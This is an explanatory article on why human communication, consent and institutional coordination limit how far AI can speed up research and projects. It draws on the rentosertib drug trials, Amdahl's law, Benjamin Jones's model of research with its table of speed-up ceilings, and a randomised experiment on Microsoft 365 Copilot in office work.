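# Limits on AI speed-up for tasks that need human communication, consent and institutional coordination

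## Why some steps wait for people however fast the analysis gets

Artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up data analysis, document drafting, product design and coding. Most large projects also require someone to explain the plan to other people, get their permission and coordinate several organisations. These steps may speed up much less, which would limit how much faster whole projects, and therefore science and the economy, can advance. Economists, AI researchers and companies that build AI disagree about how restrictive that limit is and how long it will last.

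The development of the drug rentosertib has involved both sorts of step. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, is developing it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company's AI software identified the drug's target, a protein named TNIK, and generated the molecule. The discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that going from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development took roughly 18 months. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the industry's usual time at three to five years. The 18-month figure is the company's own, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises treating it with caution.

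The drug was then tested in people, first in a trial with 78 healthy volunteers. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the next trial, in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. The final test before approval, a Phase III trial, began in 2026. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports a plan for 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, and Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that the patients will come from 47 clinical sites in China. When Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September, the lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, estimated that approval would take three to four years from the start of Phase III under favourable conditions. Each patient's treatment takes up one of those years. The other two or three are presumably needed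 to recruit 320 people who qualify and consent, run one protocol at 47 sites, and get a decision from the regulator. Because the estimate starts at Phase III, finding the molecule faster would have given Xu no reason to change it.

That trial includes three kinds of human step. Communication is any exchange in which one person needs information, an explanation or an answer from another, as when a doctor tells a patient what the trial involves. Consent is permission that is valid only if it comes from the person or community entitled to give it. Institutional coordination means getting several organisations, each with its own rules and authority, to act on one plan.

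### Task time and elapsed time

Task time is the working time a person or machine spends on a task. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of a project to its end, including waiting. A speed-up is the old time divided by the new time, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of time was measured.

Peer review of scientific papers can take far longer than the work it involves. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, or about 680 working hours, and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review per round. If an AI system did those six hours of work in six minutes, the task would go 60 times faster, but the author would hear back less than a day sooner in each round, because nearly all of the delay comes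 from finding willing reviewers and waiting for someone to get to the manuscript.

Some of those 17 weeks may only reflect how scarce reviewers' time is, so the wait could shrink if reviewers had less to do. In the same study, Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical scientists whether AI could one day make each cognitive part of a project 100 times faster. All seven who answered on experiment design thought the figure too high. For ethics approval, which today takes between 50 and 138 days on average, four of seven found it plausible. This small group therefore expected some institutional paperwork to speed up more than experiment design, although one of them also wrote that the speed of peer review and "the response of the co-authors cannot be changed".

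### Why a person stays in the step

Whether a human step can take less time depends on why a person does it. There are three possible reasons: AI lacks the skill, AI lacks the authority, or the step is a particular person's own answer.

The familiar reason a step waits for a person is that AI lacks the skill to do it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) disputes claims that AI already makes discoveries on its own. Its argument for wanting such systems begins with the point that computation can run in parallel while human judgement has to take one question at a time, which limits the rate of progress. A system that judged as well as the scientist would remove that limit, but people would still need evidence that it did. Gathering that evidence takes time, so a person may keep making the judgements for a while after the system has become good enough.

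In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and cheaper than people, and asks what would then limit science. He accepts that such an AI would also make it cheaper to choose experiments and check results, but argues that whatever reasoning cannot produce would stay scarce, such as a measurement that nobody has made or the authority that only an institution can confer. In his example, AI agents searching for a material that can survive an extreme environment propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut them to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. A project leader may then have to choose between the candidate that would teach the most and the one that an urgent mission needs. An agent could rank the two and book the instrument,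 but a named person or body would still answer for the choice.

DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the sort of institution that becomes more important if he is right, and his paper presents an argument but no measurements. The core of the argument seems to hold for medicine as well as materials, since a drug licence is valid because the regulator issued it, however good anyone else's analysis was. But people can reassign authority. A legislature could allow software to approve low-risk trials, and that step would then run at machine speed. This would require a change in the law, which a better model would not bring about by itself.

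When a task involves several organisations, each holds part of the authority. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) observes that laboratories keep using old data formats because they lack the incentives or institutional support to adopt new standards. An AI system could plausibly draft a better standard quickly, along with the software to convert every file to it, but nobody has the authority to order all the laboratories to switch.

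The remaining steps consist of a person's own answer, such as a patient's consent, a witness's testimony or a citizen's vote. Even if a model could predict with perfect accuracy that a patient will agree to join a trial, the trial would still lack her consent, because consent is something she does. Changing the rules does not help here in the way it helps with authority. A legislature can drop the duty to ask her, which will speed up the project, but the project will then go ahead without her consent. She might appoint a person or software to answer for her, but she would have to make that appointment herself.

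Better AI therefore removes only the lack of skill, but it can still help with the other two. It can draft the ethics application, find eligible patients sooner, or explain a trial to someone in her own language whenever she has time to read. Where people answer late because they lack clear information, that could save weeks. AI can also reduce the number of answers a project needs. The French drug company Sanofi says an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma treatment lunsekimig and saved at least a year (Ya Libnan, *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, 2026). This is the company's own account of one drug, but it describes a way to avoid recruiting patients for a study without changing the law or needing patients to respond faster.

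### Waits that come from biology or physics

Rentosertib's 52 weeks of treatment depend on the pace of the disease. The trial measures how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, and no one's permission can make the lungs scar faster. A rough test of whether a step is waiting for people is whether somebody's decision could end the wait today, as when a file is waiting for a regulator to read it.

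Waits for people and waits for physical or biological processes are easily confused because they occur in the same projects. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to the suggestion that better drugs could shorten trials to a year, rightly points out that a drug's chance of success and a trial's speed are separate variables. It then lists the time a body needs to metabolise a drug together with the time needed to recruit patients and satisfy regulators. Some waits involve both. One scientist surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues remarked that taking blood from 200 people needs a definite amount of time. That time depends partly on drawing and freezing the blood and partly on 200 people turning up.

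Delays from physical work and delays from waiting for people have different remedies. Good predictions reduce physical work by making most of the tries unnecessary, and this doesn't require anyone's permission. In an article carried by Ya Libnan, the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk said AI had cut its rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule from around eight to three, and each round from eight weeks to four. If the rounds run one after another, the total time falls from about 64 weeks to 12.

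Confusing steps that need people's skill with steps that need their authority also distorts estimates of AI speed-up. Hebenstreit and colleagues model a 36-month research project in which AI makes 24 months of cognitive work 100 times faster and nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, while three months of biology stay fixed. The project shrinks to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. But they classify ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, so the model makes both 100 times faster. If the ethics committee instead takes 50 days and peer review 17 weeks, one after the other and at today's pace, the project takes about nine months and the speed-up falls to about fourfold. Which estimate is more accurate depends on whether the committee and reviewers are needed for their skill or their authority, and the model does not make that distinction.

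### Amodei's question about the returns to intelligence

Much of the present discussion goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Amodei asked how quickly the world would change once "powerful AI" existed. By this he meant millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed and able to do anything a person can do through a computer.

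Amodei took his method from economics, where the marginal return to a factor of production is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while the other factors stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) highlighted this passage. Tyler Cowen, who co-writes that blog, is one of the two people Amodei credits with raising the slower view as a serious concern.

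Amodei guessed at five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, and so does "anything involving communicating with people".
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system much further ahead by being cleverer.
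- Constraints from humans. These include legal requirements on clinical trials, people's willingness to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Human steps appear under two of these headings, for different reasons. Amodei can list talking to people beside cell cultures because, although his imagined AI is a superb communicator, the person at the other end still makes the conversation slow. He treats laws and habits as obstacles that are often wasteful, but also as limits that an aligned AI, one that shares human aims, would not want to break.

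Amodei expects the limits to shift. A constraint that is hard in the short run may loosen later, as AI helps to develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, to improve the clinical trial system, or to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Developing the laboratory methods mostly takes skill, while the other two changes need legislators and regulators to agree, so AI can propose them but not enact them. Amodei makes a similar point when he writes that individuals tend to adopt most health and consumer technologies, while the technologies that really get stuck, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions.

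His essay rejects both the view that powerful AI would transform the world within seconds or days and the view that social factors or missing data would leave it with very little to add. He guessed that discoveries in biology would come at least ten times faster than they do today. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July 2026 he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year. According to the article, he attributed this to the AI itself, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research.

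In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagree about how quickly AI's effects will spread. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, holds that AI has to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes cost money, so its effects will spread gradually over decades whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, grants that the most conservative adopters will determine when AI takes over the last job. But she worries about where the first drastic effects will appear. She expects them inside AI companies, which could use AI almost entirely to build better AI and surprise everyone else within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century's worth of technological progress arriving in a decade, but still expects the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to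 limit how fast good decisions can be made.

Even those who expect fast change accept that human steps are slow, but they think a great deal can happen without those steps. Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if internal records from the AI companies showed AI systems handling procurement and moving significant sums of money, with people deferring to them across broad domains. He replied that this would be strong evidence and would change his views substantially.

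## How an unaccelerated step limits the speed of a whole project

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which the team spends 60 on analysis and 40 waiting for a partner organisation to sign an agreement, a committee to meet and an expert to answer questions. Each step starts when the one before it ends. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the analysis takes 6 weeks and the project takes 46, a speed-up by a factor of about 2.2. If AI made the analysis instant, the project would still take 40 weeks, only six fewer than with the tenfold improvement, and the speed-up would be 2.5.

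The general rule is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer scientist, presented the argument at a conference in 1967, and it concerned how much faster a computer runs a program when it has more resources. To derive it, set the project's old elapsed time at 1 and let f be the share of that time that stays fixed. The remaining share, 1 − f, gets s times faster and so takes (1 − f)/s. The new elapsed time is the sum of the two, so:

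speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, (1 − f)/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. In the example f is 0.4, and 1/0.4 is 2.5.

The law is arithmetic, so people who disagree about its consequences usually disagree about f. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5% of a project's timeline. Making them 100 times faster would then shorten the project by slightly less than 5%. Hebenstreit and colleagues count two thirds of their model project as cognitive work, so making that work 100 times faster would alone cut the project to about a third of its length.

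The faster AI makes the analysis, the more a project gains, proportionally, from each week cut from a human wait. In the example, halving the team's 40 weeks of waiting before AI would have shortened the project from 100 weeks to 80, making it 1.25 times faster. Once the analysis runs ten times faster, saving the same 20 weeks shortens the project from 46 weeks to 26 (6 of analysis and 20 of waiting), making it nearly 1.8 times faster. Together, the two changes make the project 3.8 times faster than it was originally.

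### Steps that run at the same time

So far, each step has started only after the previous one finished. In real projects some steps overlap, and the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, determines the elapsed time. Suppose all 40 weeks of waiting can start on the first day and run alongside the 60 weeks of analysis. Without AI, the project takes 60 weeks. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the project still takes 40 weeks because of the waiting, so the speed-up is only 1.5. Analysis that was just 1.5 times faster would give the same result, because it would also take 40 weeks.

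Overlapping the analysis with the waiting also saves less time once AI has shortened the analysis. It saves 40 weeks when the analysis takes 60 weeks, but only 6 when the analysis takes 6. Overlapping the waits with each other still helps. If the 40 weeks of waiting are two 20-week approvals and the team applies for both at once, the project takes 26 weeks, the same as if each body had decided twice as fast. This works only if neither body insists on seeing the other's decision first.

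A team can also use faster analysis to do more work in the same time. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that Amdahl's law assumes a problem of fixed size, whereas people with a more powerful computer tend to give it bigger problems. If the team still spends 60 weeks on analysis but works ten times faster, it does what used to be 600 weeks of analysis. With the 40 weeks of waiting, the project still takes 100 weeks but covers what would have taken 640 at the old speed, a gain of 6.4 times. That gain is real if the project needed more analysis.

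Alternatively, the team can run many projects side by side. A laboratory that starts one project a week and waits 40 weeks for permission on each will still finish one a week after the initial wait, provided the people it waits for can handle the extra files. But if each project in a series needs the result of the last, the laboratory can complete at most one of them every 40 weeks, however many other projects it has running. How much a slow human step holds back a field therefore depends partly on how much of the field's work builds on earlier results in this way.

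### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law covers only time. A research manager also has a budget, and when one kind of work becomes cheaper, she can spend the savings on another. Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones builds a model around that choice in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The model describes how a laboratory, a company or a field turns spending on people and machines into progress on an outcome as narrow as the shape of a protein or as broad as human longevity.

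Three quantities drive his results: the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and the bottleneck parameter θ, which measures how far strength at one task can make up for weakness at another. Machines here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The rate of progress is

Ż = ζZ^φ × [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ below 0

where Z is the outcome, Ż is how fast it improves, and r(j) is the output of research task j. For a machine task, r(j) is the machine's productivity multiplied by the amount of machinery the manager pays for. For a human task it is a person's productivity multiplied by the amount of labour. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ captures whether progress gets easier or harder as more of it accumulates. The expression in brackets, raised to the power 1/θ, is a kind of average of the outputs of all the tasks, and the value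 of θ fixes which kind.

If two tasks each have an output of 1 and one of them rises to 100, the ordinary average (θ = 1) rises to 50.5, the geometric mean (θ = 0) to 10, and the harmonic mean (θ = −1) to about 1.98. The harmonic mean would reach 2 only if the improved output became infinite. As θ falls, the worst task counts for more. Economists often express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ). When θ = −1, σ is one half, and whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave the example of a cancer research programme that becomes infinitely good at half its tasks and, with a harmonic average, doubles its output.

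In the model the manager divides a fixed budget among the tasks so as to get the most progress, and gives a task to a machine only if the machine does it more cheaply than a person. American and OECD statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending, so Jones mostly works with a machine share of one third. With that share and θ = −1, making the machines λ times more productive multiplies the rate of progress by

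1 / (1 − ⅓(1 − 1/√λ))²

For a hundredfold improvement this comes to about 2.04, and for an infinite improvement it is 2.25. The returns diminish because the manager moves money away from machines as they improve. After the hundredfold improvement, machines take only about 5% of the budget, so improving them further has little effect.

Even 2.25 is a high estimate, since much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes. If AI does half of the machine tasks and the rest stay unchanged, infinitely capable AI multiplies progress by only 1.44.

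In both of these cases, people keep all the tasks they do today. The results are very different if AI also takes over human tasks. If people still do a fraction ρ of their present tasks and machines become infinitely good at everything else, progress rises by a factor of 1/(⅔ρ)². This ceiling is 4 when AI takes over 25% of human tasks (ρ = 0.75) and 225 when it takes over 90% (ρ = 0.1). The table below adds cases where machines improve by a finite amount. Jones gives the ceilings for 0%, 25% and 90% of human tasks, and the other entries follow from his general formula, assuming machines begin with half the tasks and a third of the spending.

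| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times better | Machines 100 times better | Machines infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Jones's main conclusion is that automating more tasks usually speeds up progress more than improving the machines (raising λ). Amodei's millions of genius-level systems would correspond to a very large λ. But if they could do fewer than half of today's human research tasks, in this model they would raise progress by just under tenfold at most, however capable they were. Automation without better machines also has a limited effect. If machines took over every human task but were only as cost-effective as they are now, progress would rise by 2.25 times.

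The figure of 225 requires every machine task to become infinitely productive, including those done by telescopes and particle accelerators. With machines 100 times better, which would already be extraordinary, the figure is 59. All these multiples describe the initial jump. Jones cites evidence that a given percentage rate of progress has become harder to sustain as progress has accumulated, both in the economy as a whole and in the long improvement of computer chips. Where that holds, later gains will be smaller than the first.

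### Why the same one-third share gives 1.5 and 2.25

Jones notes that Amdahl's law is a harmonic average of speeds, with θ = −1. Yet if a step that takes up one third of a project becomes instant, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/(⅔), or 1.5, while Jones's formula gives 2.25 because it assumes that the money freed from that step is spent on the remaining ones.

A hypothetical laboratory spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on researchers. Each project takes 30 weeks of machine work followed by 60 weeks of human work. If the machine work becomes instant and free, a project takes 60 weeks instead of 90, which is the 1.5-fold speed-up given by Amdahl's law. The laboratory then uses the $1 million a year it saves to hire 50% more researchers. If the larger staff does the human work 1.5 times as fast, a project takes 40 weeks, and the total speed-up is 90/40 = 2.25, or 1.5 × 1.5.

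Jones's other ceilings at θ = −1 are also products of two equal factors. The 1.44 is 1.2 × 1.2, the 4 is 2 × 2, and the 225 is 15 × 15. The first factor comes from removing the machine tasks' share of the delay, and the second comes from spending the freed money on the remaining steps. If money could not speed up those steps, the ceilings would be 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 15. Anyone who uses 225 in a forecast is therefore assuming that managers can buy speed in human tasks.

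### When money can shorten a human wait

The assumption is reasonable for some steps. A journal with more money could shorten the wait for peer review by paying reviewers or hiring more editors to chase them. An agency with a backlog of applications could hire more staff. These waits exist because skilled people are short of time, and money can buy more of their time.

One laboratory's experience may not carry over to a whole field. Jones takes wages as given because research and development is only about 3% of the economy. A single laboratory can hire more toxicologists by outbidding its neighbours. But if AI frees up money in every laboratory at once and they all want toxicologists, toxicologists' pay will rise first, and their number will grow only as fast as people can train. In the discussion after Jones's talk, Huiyu Li of the San Francisco Fed observed that as machines improve, a growing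 share of income goes to whoever does the bottleneck tasks. Jones agreed, and added that bottlenecks can also slow growth. If the extra spending went entirely into higher pay, the second factor of 1.5 would disappear, leaving only the 1.5 from Amdahl's law.

Other waits stay the same length no matter how much the laboratory spends. Suppose that 30 of its 60 weeks of human work are instead a legally required notice period in which the public can object. The researchers' $2 million covers the other 30 weeks, and hiring 50% more researchers cuts those weeks to 20. The project then takes 50 weeks instead of 90, a speed-up of 1.8. Even unlimited money and AI could not get it below 30 weeks. In Jones's model, by contrast, doubling the budget always doubles the rate of progress.

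When a decision belongs to one person, such as a minister who must sign a plan or a patient deciding whether to join a trial, a project can't hire someone else to make it. Money can get that person better information sooner, but they still have to decide. An official who must decide every case herself also has limited hours, which limits how many projects a field can finish as well as how fast each one goes. A notice period restricts a field less, because a hundred projects can wait through their notice periods at the same time.

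It would be useful to know how the waits for people in research divide between these types. Jones's model cannot be used to tell them apart because it has only one kind of human labour, which is equally productive at every task and available at a known wage.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The ceilings also depend on θ, and the effect is much larger when AI takes over more human tasks. If AI takes over no further human tasks, the ceiling is 3.4 at θ = −½ and 1.8 at θ = −2. If it takes over 90% of the remaining human tasks, the ceiling is 3,375 at θ = −½ and about 58 at θ = −2. At θ = 0 there is no ceiling.

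Jones's most direct evidence for θ = −1 is his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a similar equation separately to each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimate of θ was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median one. The result is impressively consistent, but it comes from variation in people rather than machines. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the same principles apply.

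Applying the estimate of θ to AI is a big extrapolation. The gap between a strong scientist and a weak one is small compared with a hundredfold improvement in a machine, and θ may not stay the same so far outside the range of the data. A value of −1 may also be too optimistic for steps that need someone's permission, because good analysis cannot make up for a missing permit in the way that a good statistician can make up for a colleague's weak analysis. This second point is speculative, since nobody seems to have estimated θ for tasks of that kind.

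Jones offers two rougher tests. One is whether failure at a single task ruins the whole, as a missing engine does for a rocket. If so, θ is 0 or lower. But this test cannot distinguish 0 from −1, and in his model gains are unlimited at 0 but have a ceiling of 2.25 at −1.

The other test is whether progress exploded in the past when an important research task became much easier. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take Jones's whole lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes enormously improved human observation, but astronomers still struggle to understand dark matter. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, solved one step of drug design, but many experimental steps remain after it.

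These examples make it hard to believe that θ is well above zero, but they are weaker evidence that it is −1. Jones conceded in his talk that it is hard to know how to measure the rate of progress in economics. His model also allows another explanation, that the remaining problems got harder (a low φ) while the tools got better. A field in that position would advance at a steady pace even if its bottlenecks were mild.

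Other economists combine the stages of research differently. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, splits research productivity into question generation, idea generation, design generation and testing, and multiplies the four together. If AI makes the first three stages ten times better and leaves testing unchanged, multiplication gives a thousandfold gain, while a harmonic average with equal weights gives about threefold before any funding shifts between stages. Oettl's slides describe a bottleneck at any stage as a constraint on the whole pipeline. When the stages are multiplied, a weak stage reduces the total proportionally but doesn't limit how much improvements in the other stages can raise it.

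The harmonic average is the right way to combine the stages when the question is how long a project takes, because the times of successive steps add up. Multiplication fits better when good early work makes each later test more valuable. For example, an AI system that chooses drug candidates well does not shorten the trials, but more of them succeed. If one candidate in ten works today, perfect selection could yield ten times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, but no more, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. So the gains from better selection are also limited, though the limit may be much higher than the limit on how much faster the project can finish.

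### Firms can redesign the work

Jones's calculations hold the list of research tasks fixed and vary only who or what does each one. Firms can also change the list. Sanofi, for example, says it skipped a dose-selection study. A company can also drop an internal sign-off, combine three meetings into one or apply for two approvals at once. In the 100-week example, such changes could plausibly cut the waiting from 40 weeks to 20. On this view, calculations based on today's workflow understate AI's long-run effect, and the modest gains of the first few years are weak evidence of that effect.

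Economists have not settled how much this matters. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a research review by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, says one camp believes the economy is still adjusting and organisational frictions are delaying the visible gains. The review concludes that the literature does not yet show which interpretation is right. It traces forecasters' sharpest disagreements to the share of tasks AI affects, how fast firms adopt it, and how much they invest in the changes it requires.

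Redesign may not remove most bottlenecks. Firms have had fifty years to reorganise around computers, and in that time, by Jones's figures, the number of calculations a dollar can buy rose by a factor of about 10^17, while total factor productivity, the economy's output per unit of labour and capital combined, roughly tripled. Redesign can also create new human work. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, remarks that AI "reallocates bottlenecks" as well as making research faster. This is one researcher's impression, but the economist Bronwyn Hall found something similar on a larger scale when she discussed Jones's paper. Computing transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people still did a high share of the important ones. New instruments can create new human tasks, and where a single mistake can ruin a project, someone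 has to check the machine's output.

The history of computing is not decisive, though, because earlier computers could not do most work that involves language or judgement. Jones thinks AI may succeed in services where older machines did little, such as medical diagnosis and drafting contracts. Steps are also easiest to redesign when one firm controls them. A company can abolish its own second round of sign-off within days, but it can't abolish a regulator's sign-off.

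Jones suggests settling some of this by experiment. Researchers would define an outcome, list every task that leads to it, measure how well people and AI do each one, and then vary the inputs to estimate θ. He cites PaperBench as a step in that direction. It breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system he cites could do 21% of them in 2025, which is a poor guide to what current models can do. But replicating a machine-learning paper rarely requires anyone's permission. Jones's list of steps for an economics project that uses American administrative data includes getting the Census Bureau's approval at the start and completing its disclosure process at the end. A benchmark that tested only the steps in between would overstate how much of the project AI can take over.

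## Communication and agreement inside organisations

A company can usually change its own procedures without outside permission, but its employees still have to tell each other things and agree on what to do. Software can't reduce the time this takes to zero, because people read and listen at limited speeds. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 6,000-word proposal takes about 25 minutes to read, even if an AI system wrote it in one minute. Ten readers would spend more than four hours in total. Presenting it to them aloud at 150 words a minute, a common speaking pace, would take 40 minutes.

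The elapsed time is usually much longer, because people have other things to do. If the ten readers need to discuss the proposal, they must all be free at once. Suppose each person is free for half of a 40-hour working week, and their schedules are unrelated. Five people would then share about one free hour a week, and ten people would share about one every 26 weeks. In practice, colleagues shorten the wait by moving less important appointments, but each extra participant still makes a meeting harder to arrange.

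The number of possible conversations also grows faster than the group. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and fifty form 1,225. Organisations avoid most of these conversations by dividing people into teams. If the fifty people form ten teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, 145 pairs remain (100 inside the teams and 45 among the leaders). This adds some delay, because a question from an engineer in one team to an engineer in another may have to pass through two leaders.

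Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used the same formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding people to a late software project tends to make it later. Newcomers need training from people who are already busy, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built a theory of team size on costs like these in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). In their model, a larger team lets each member specialise more, which raises output per person, but also makes the specialists harder to coordinate. The coordination costs include communication, conflicts of interest and free-riding. For a given level of knowledge, output per person is B(n) − C(n), where n is team size, B is the benefit of specialising and C is the cost of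 coordinating. The best team size is the one at which an extra member would raise B and C by the same amount.

AI could increase or decrease the best team size. If it makes coordination less time-consuming, larger teams become worthwhile, and people may end up spending as much time coordinating as before. If it lets one person do work that used to need several specialists, large teams have less of an advantage and the best size falls.

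### Passing on information and reaching a decision

AI can already reduce the time it takes to pass on information. A 600-word summary of the proposal takes two and a half minutes to read instead of 25. Somebody who missed a meeting can read an account of it, so fewer people need to be free at the same time. But readers have to trust that the summary left out nothing they needed.

For a decision to bind the people involved, each person with a say has to form a view, hear the objections and accept the outcome. They often also need to know that the others have accepted it. For example, a finance director may release money only if the engineering director commits staff, and the engineering director may commit staff only if the money is certain. They can resolve this by committing in front of each other in a meeting, but not by each reading a private summary. Software could collect and display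 their answers without a meeting, but each director would still have to give one.

### The Copilot experiment

The best evidence on how AI changes office communication comes from a randomised experiment that Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. They studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half of the workers, randomly chosen, received a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. The firms agreed to keep the random assignment for six months, and using the tool was voluntary. The researchers relied on telemetry, the records that software automatically keeps of its use. These records showed how long a person spent in a meeting but not what anyone said.

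Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email and 5.2 hours in video meetings on Microsoft Teams. Together these make up about 42% of a 40-hour week, not counting chat messages or in-person meetings.

The table gives the main results from the May 2025 version of the paper. Regular users are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant.

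| Measure | Average before | Change for everyone offered a licence | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Teams meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.1* | +0.2* |
| Email conversations replied to, per week | 13.6 | −0.1* | −0.2* |
| Hours from an email's arrival to the reply | 16.4 | −0.2* | −0.5* |
| Hours from start to completion, documents with co-authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |
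| Hours from start to completion, documents without co-authors | 158 | +0.6* | +1.1* |

Regular users of Copilot spent 31% less time on email and gained about four hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of at least half an hour. But they replied to about as many conversations as before, and colleagues did not get answers measurably sooner. Within the margin of error, replies came at most about an hour earlier, against an average wait of more than 16 hours.

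Meeting time did not fall, even though workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program. In Teams, Copilot could summarise a discussion, list follow-up tasks or tell latecomers what they had missed. The estimate rules out an average fall of more than a few minutes a week among regular users.

Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations for why time in meetings stayed the same. Copilot may have made meetings more useful, so that people chose to do more in them and used up the time saved. Or the time may not have changed because a worker can reorganise her own inbox alone but has to persuade her colleagues before she can shorten a meeting. They favour the second explanation, because the first should have changed the kinds of meeting people attended, and they found little sign of that. Workers with a licence did become slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which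 each of them could decide alone.

Documents with co-authors are a partial exception to this pattern. Regular Copilot users finished them 25% sooner, in about nine days instead of twelve, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 18 to 127 hours saved). Documents without co-authors took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot helped people keep up with each other's edits. Co-authors can also work on a document at different times, which may be why this kind of joint work sped up when meetings did not.

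### Why the email figure keeps changing

Different versions of the paper by Dillon and colleagues give quite different time savings for people who used Copilot. The first reported 3 hours a week, or 25%, from a sample of 6,000 workers. The May 2025 version raised this to 3.6 hours. A 2026 revision puts it at about 2 hours, or 17%, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. The average saving across everyone offered a licence has barely changed, at 1.4, 1.3 and 1.4 hours.

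The drop to 2 hours seems to come mainly from a broader definition of a user. To estimate the saving per user, the researchers divide the average saving for everyone offered a licence by the extra share of workers who became users because of it. In the May 2025 version, the average saving was 1.29 hours and the saving per user was 3.56 hours, which implies an extra share of about 36%. This method credits the whole saving to regular users, so it assumes that occasional users saved nothing. The revision counts as users the 80% of licensed workers who used Copilot in the second half of the trial, which spreads a similar total saving over many more people. The average of 1.3 to 1.4 hours for everyone offered a licence is the safest figure to quote, because it doesn't depend on who counts as a user.

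The researchers treated emails opened within 15 minutes of each other as one session, so their measure of email time can include other work done in between. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, used a narrower measure and found that workers spent only 3 hours a week reading email. Those who used Copilot at least once a week cut that by half an hour. Since Copilot users bunched their email into fewer sessions, part of the larger saving may reflect fewer interruptions rather than less time on email.

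### What the experiment leaves open

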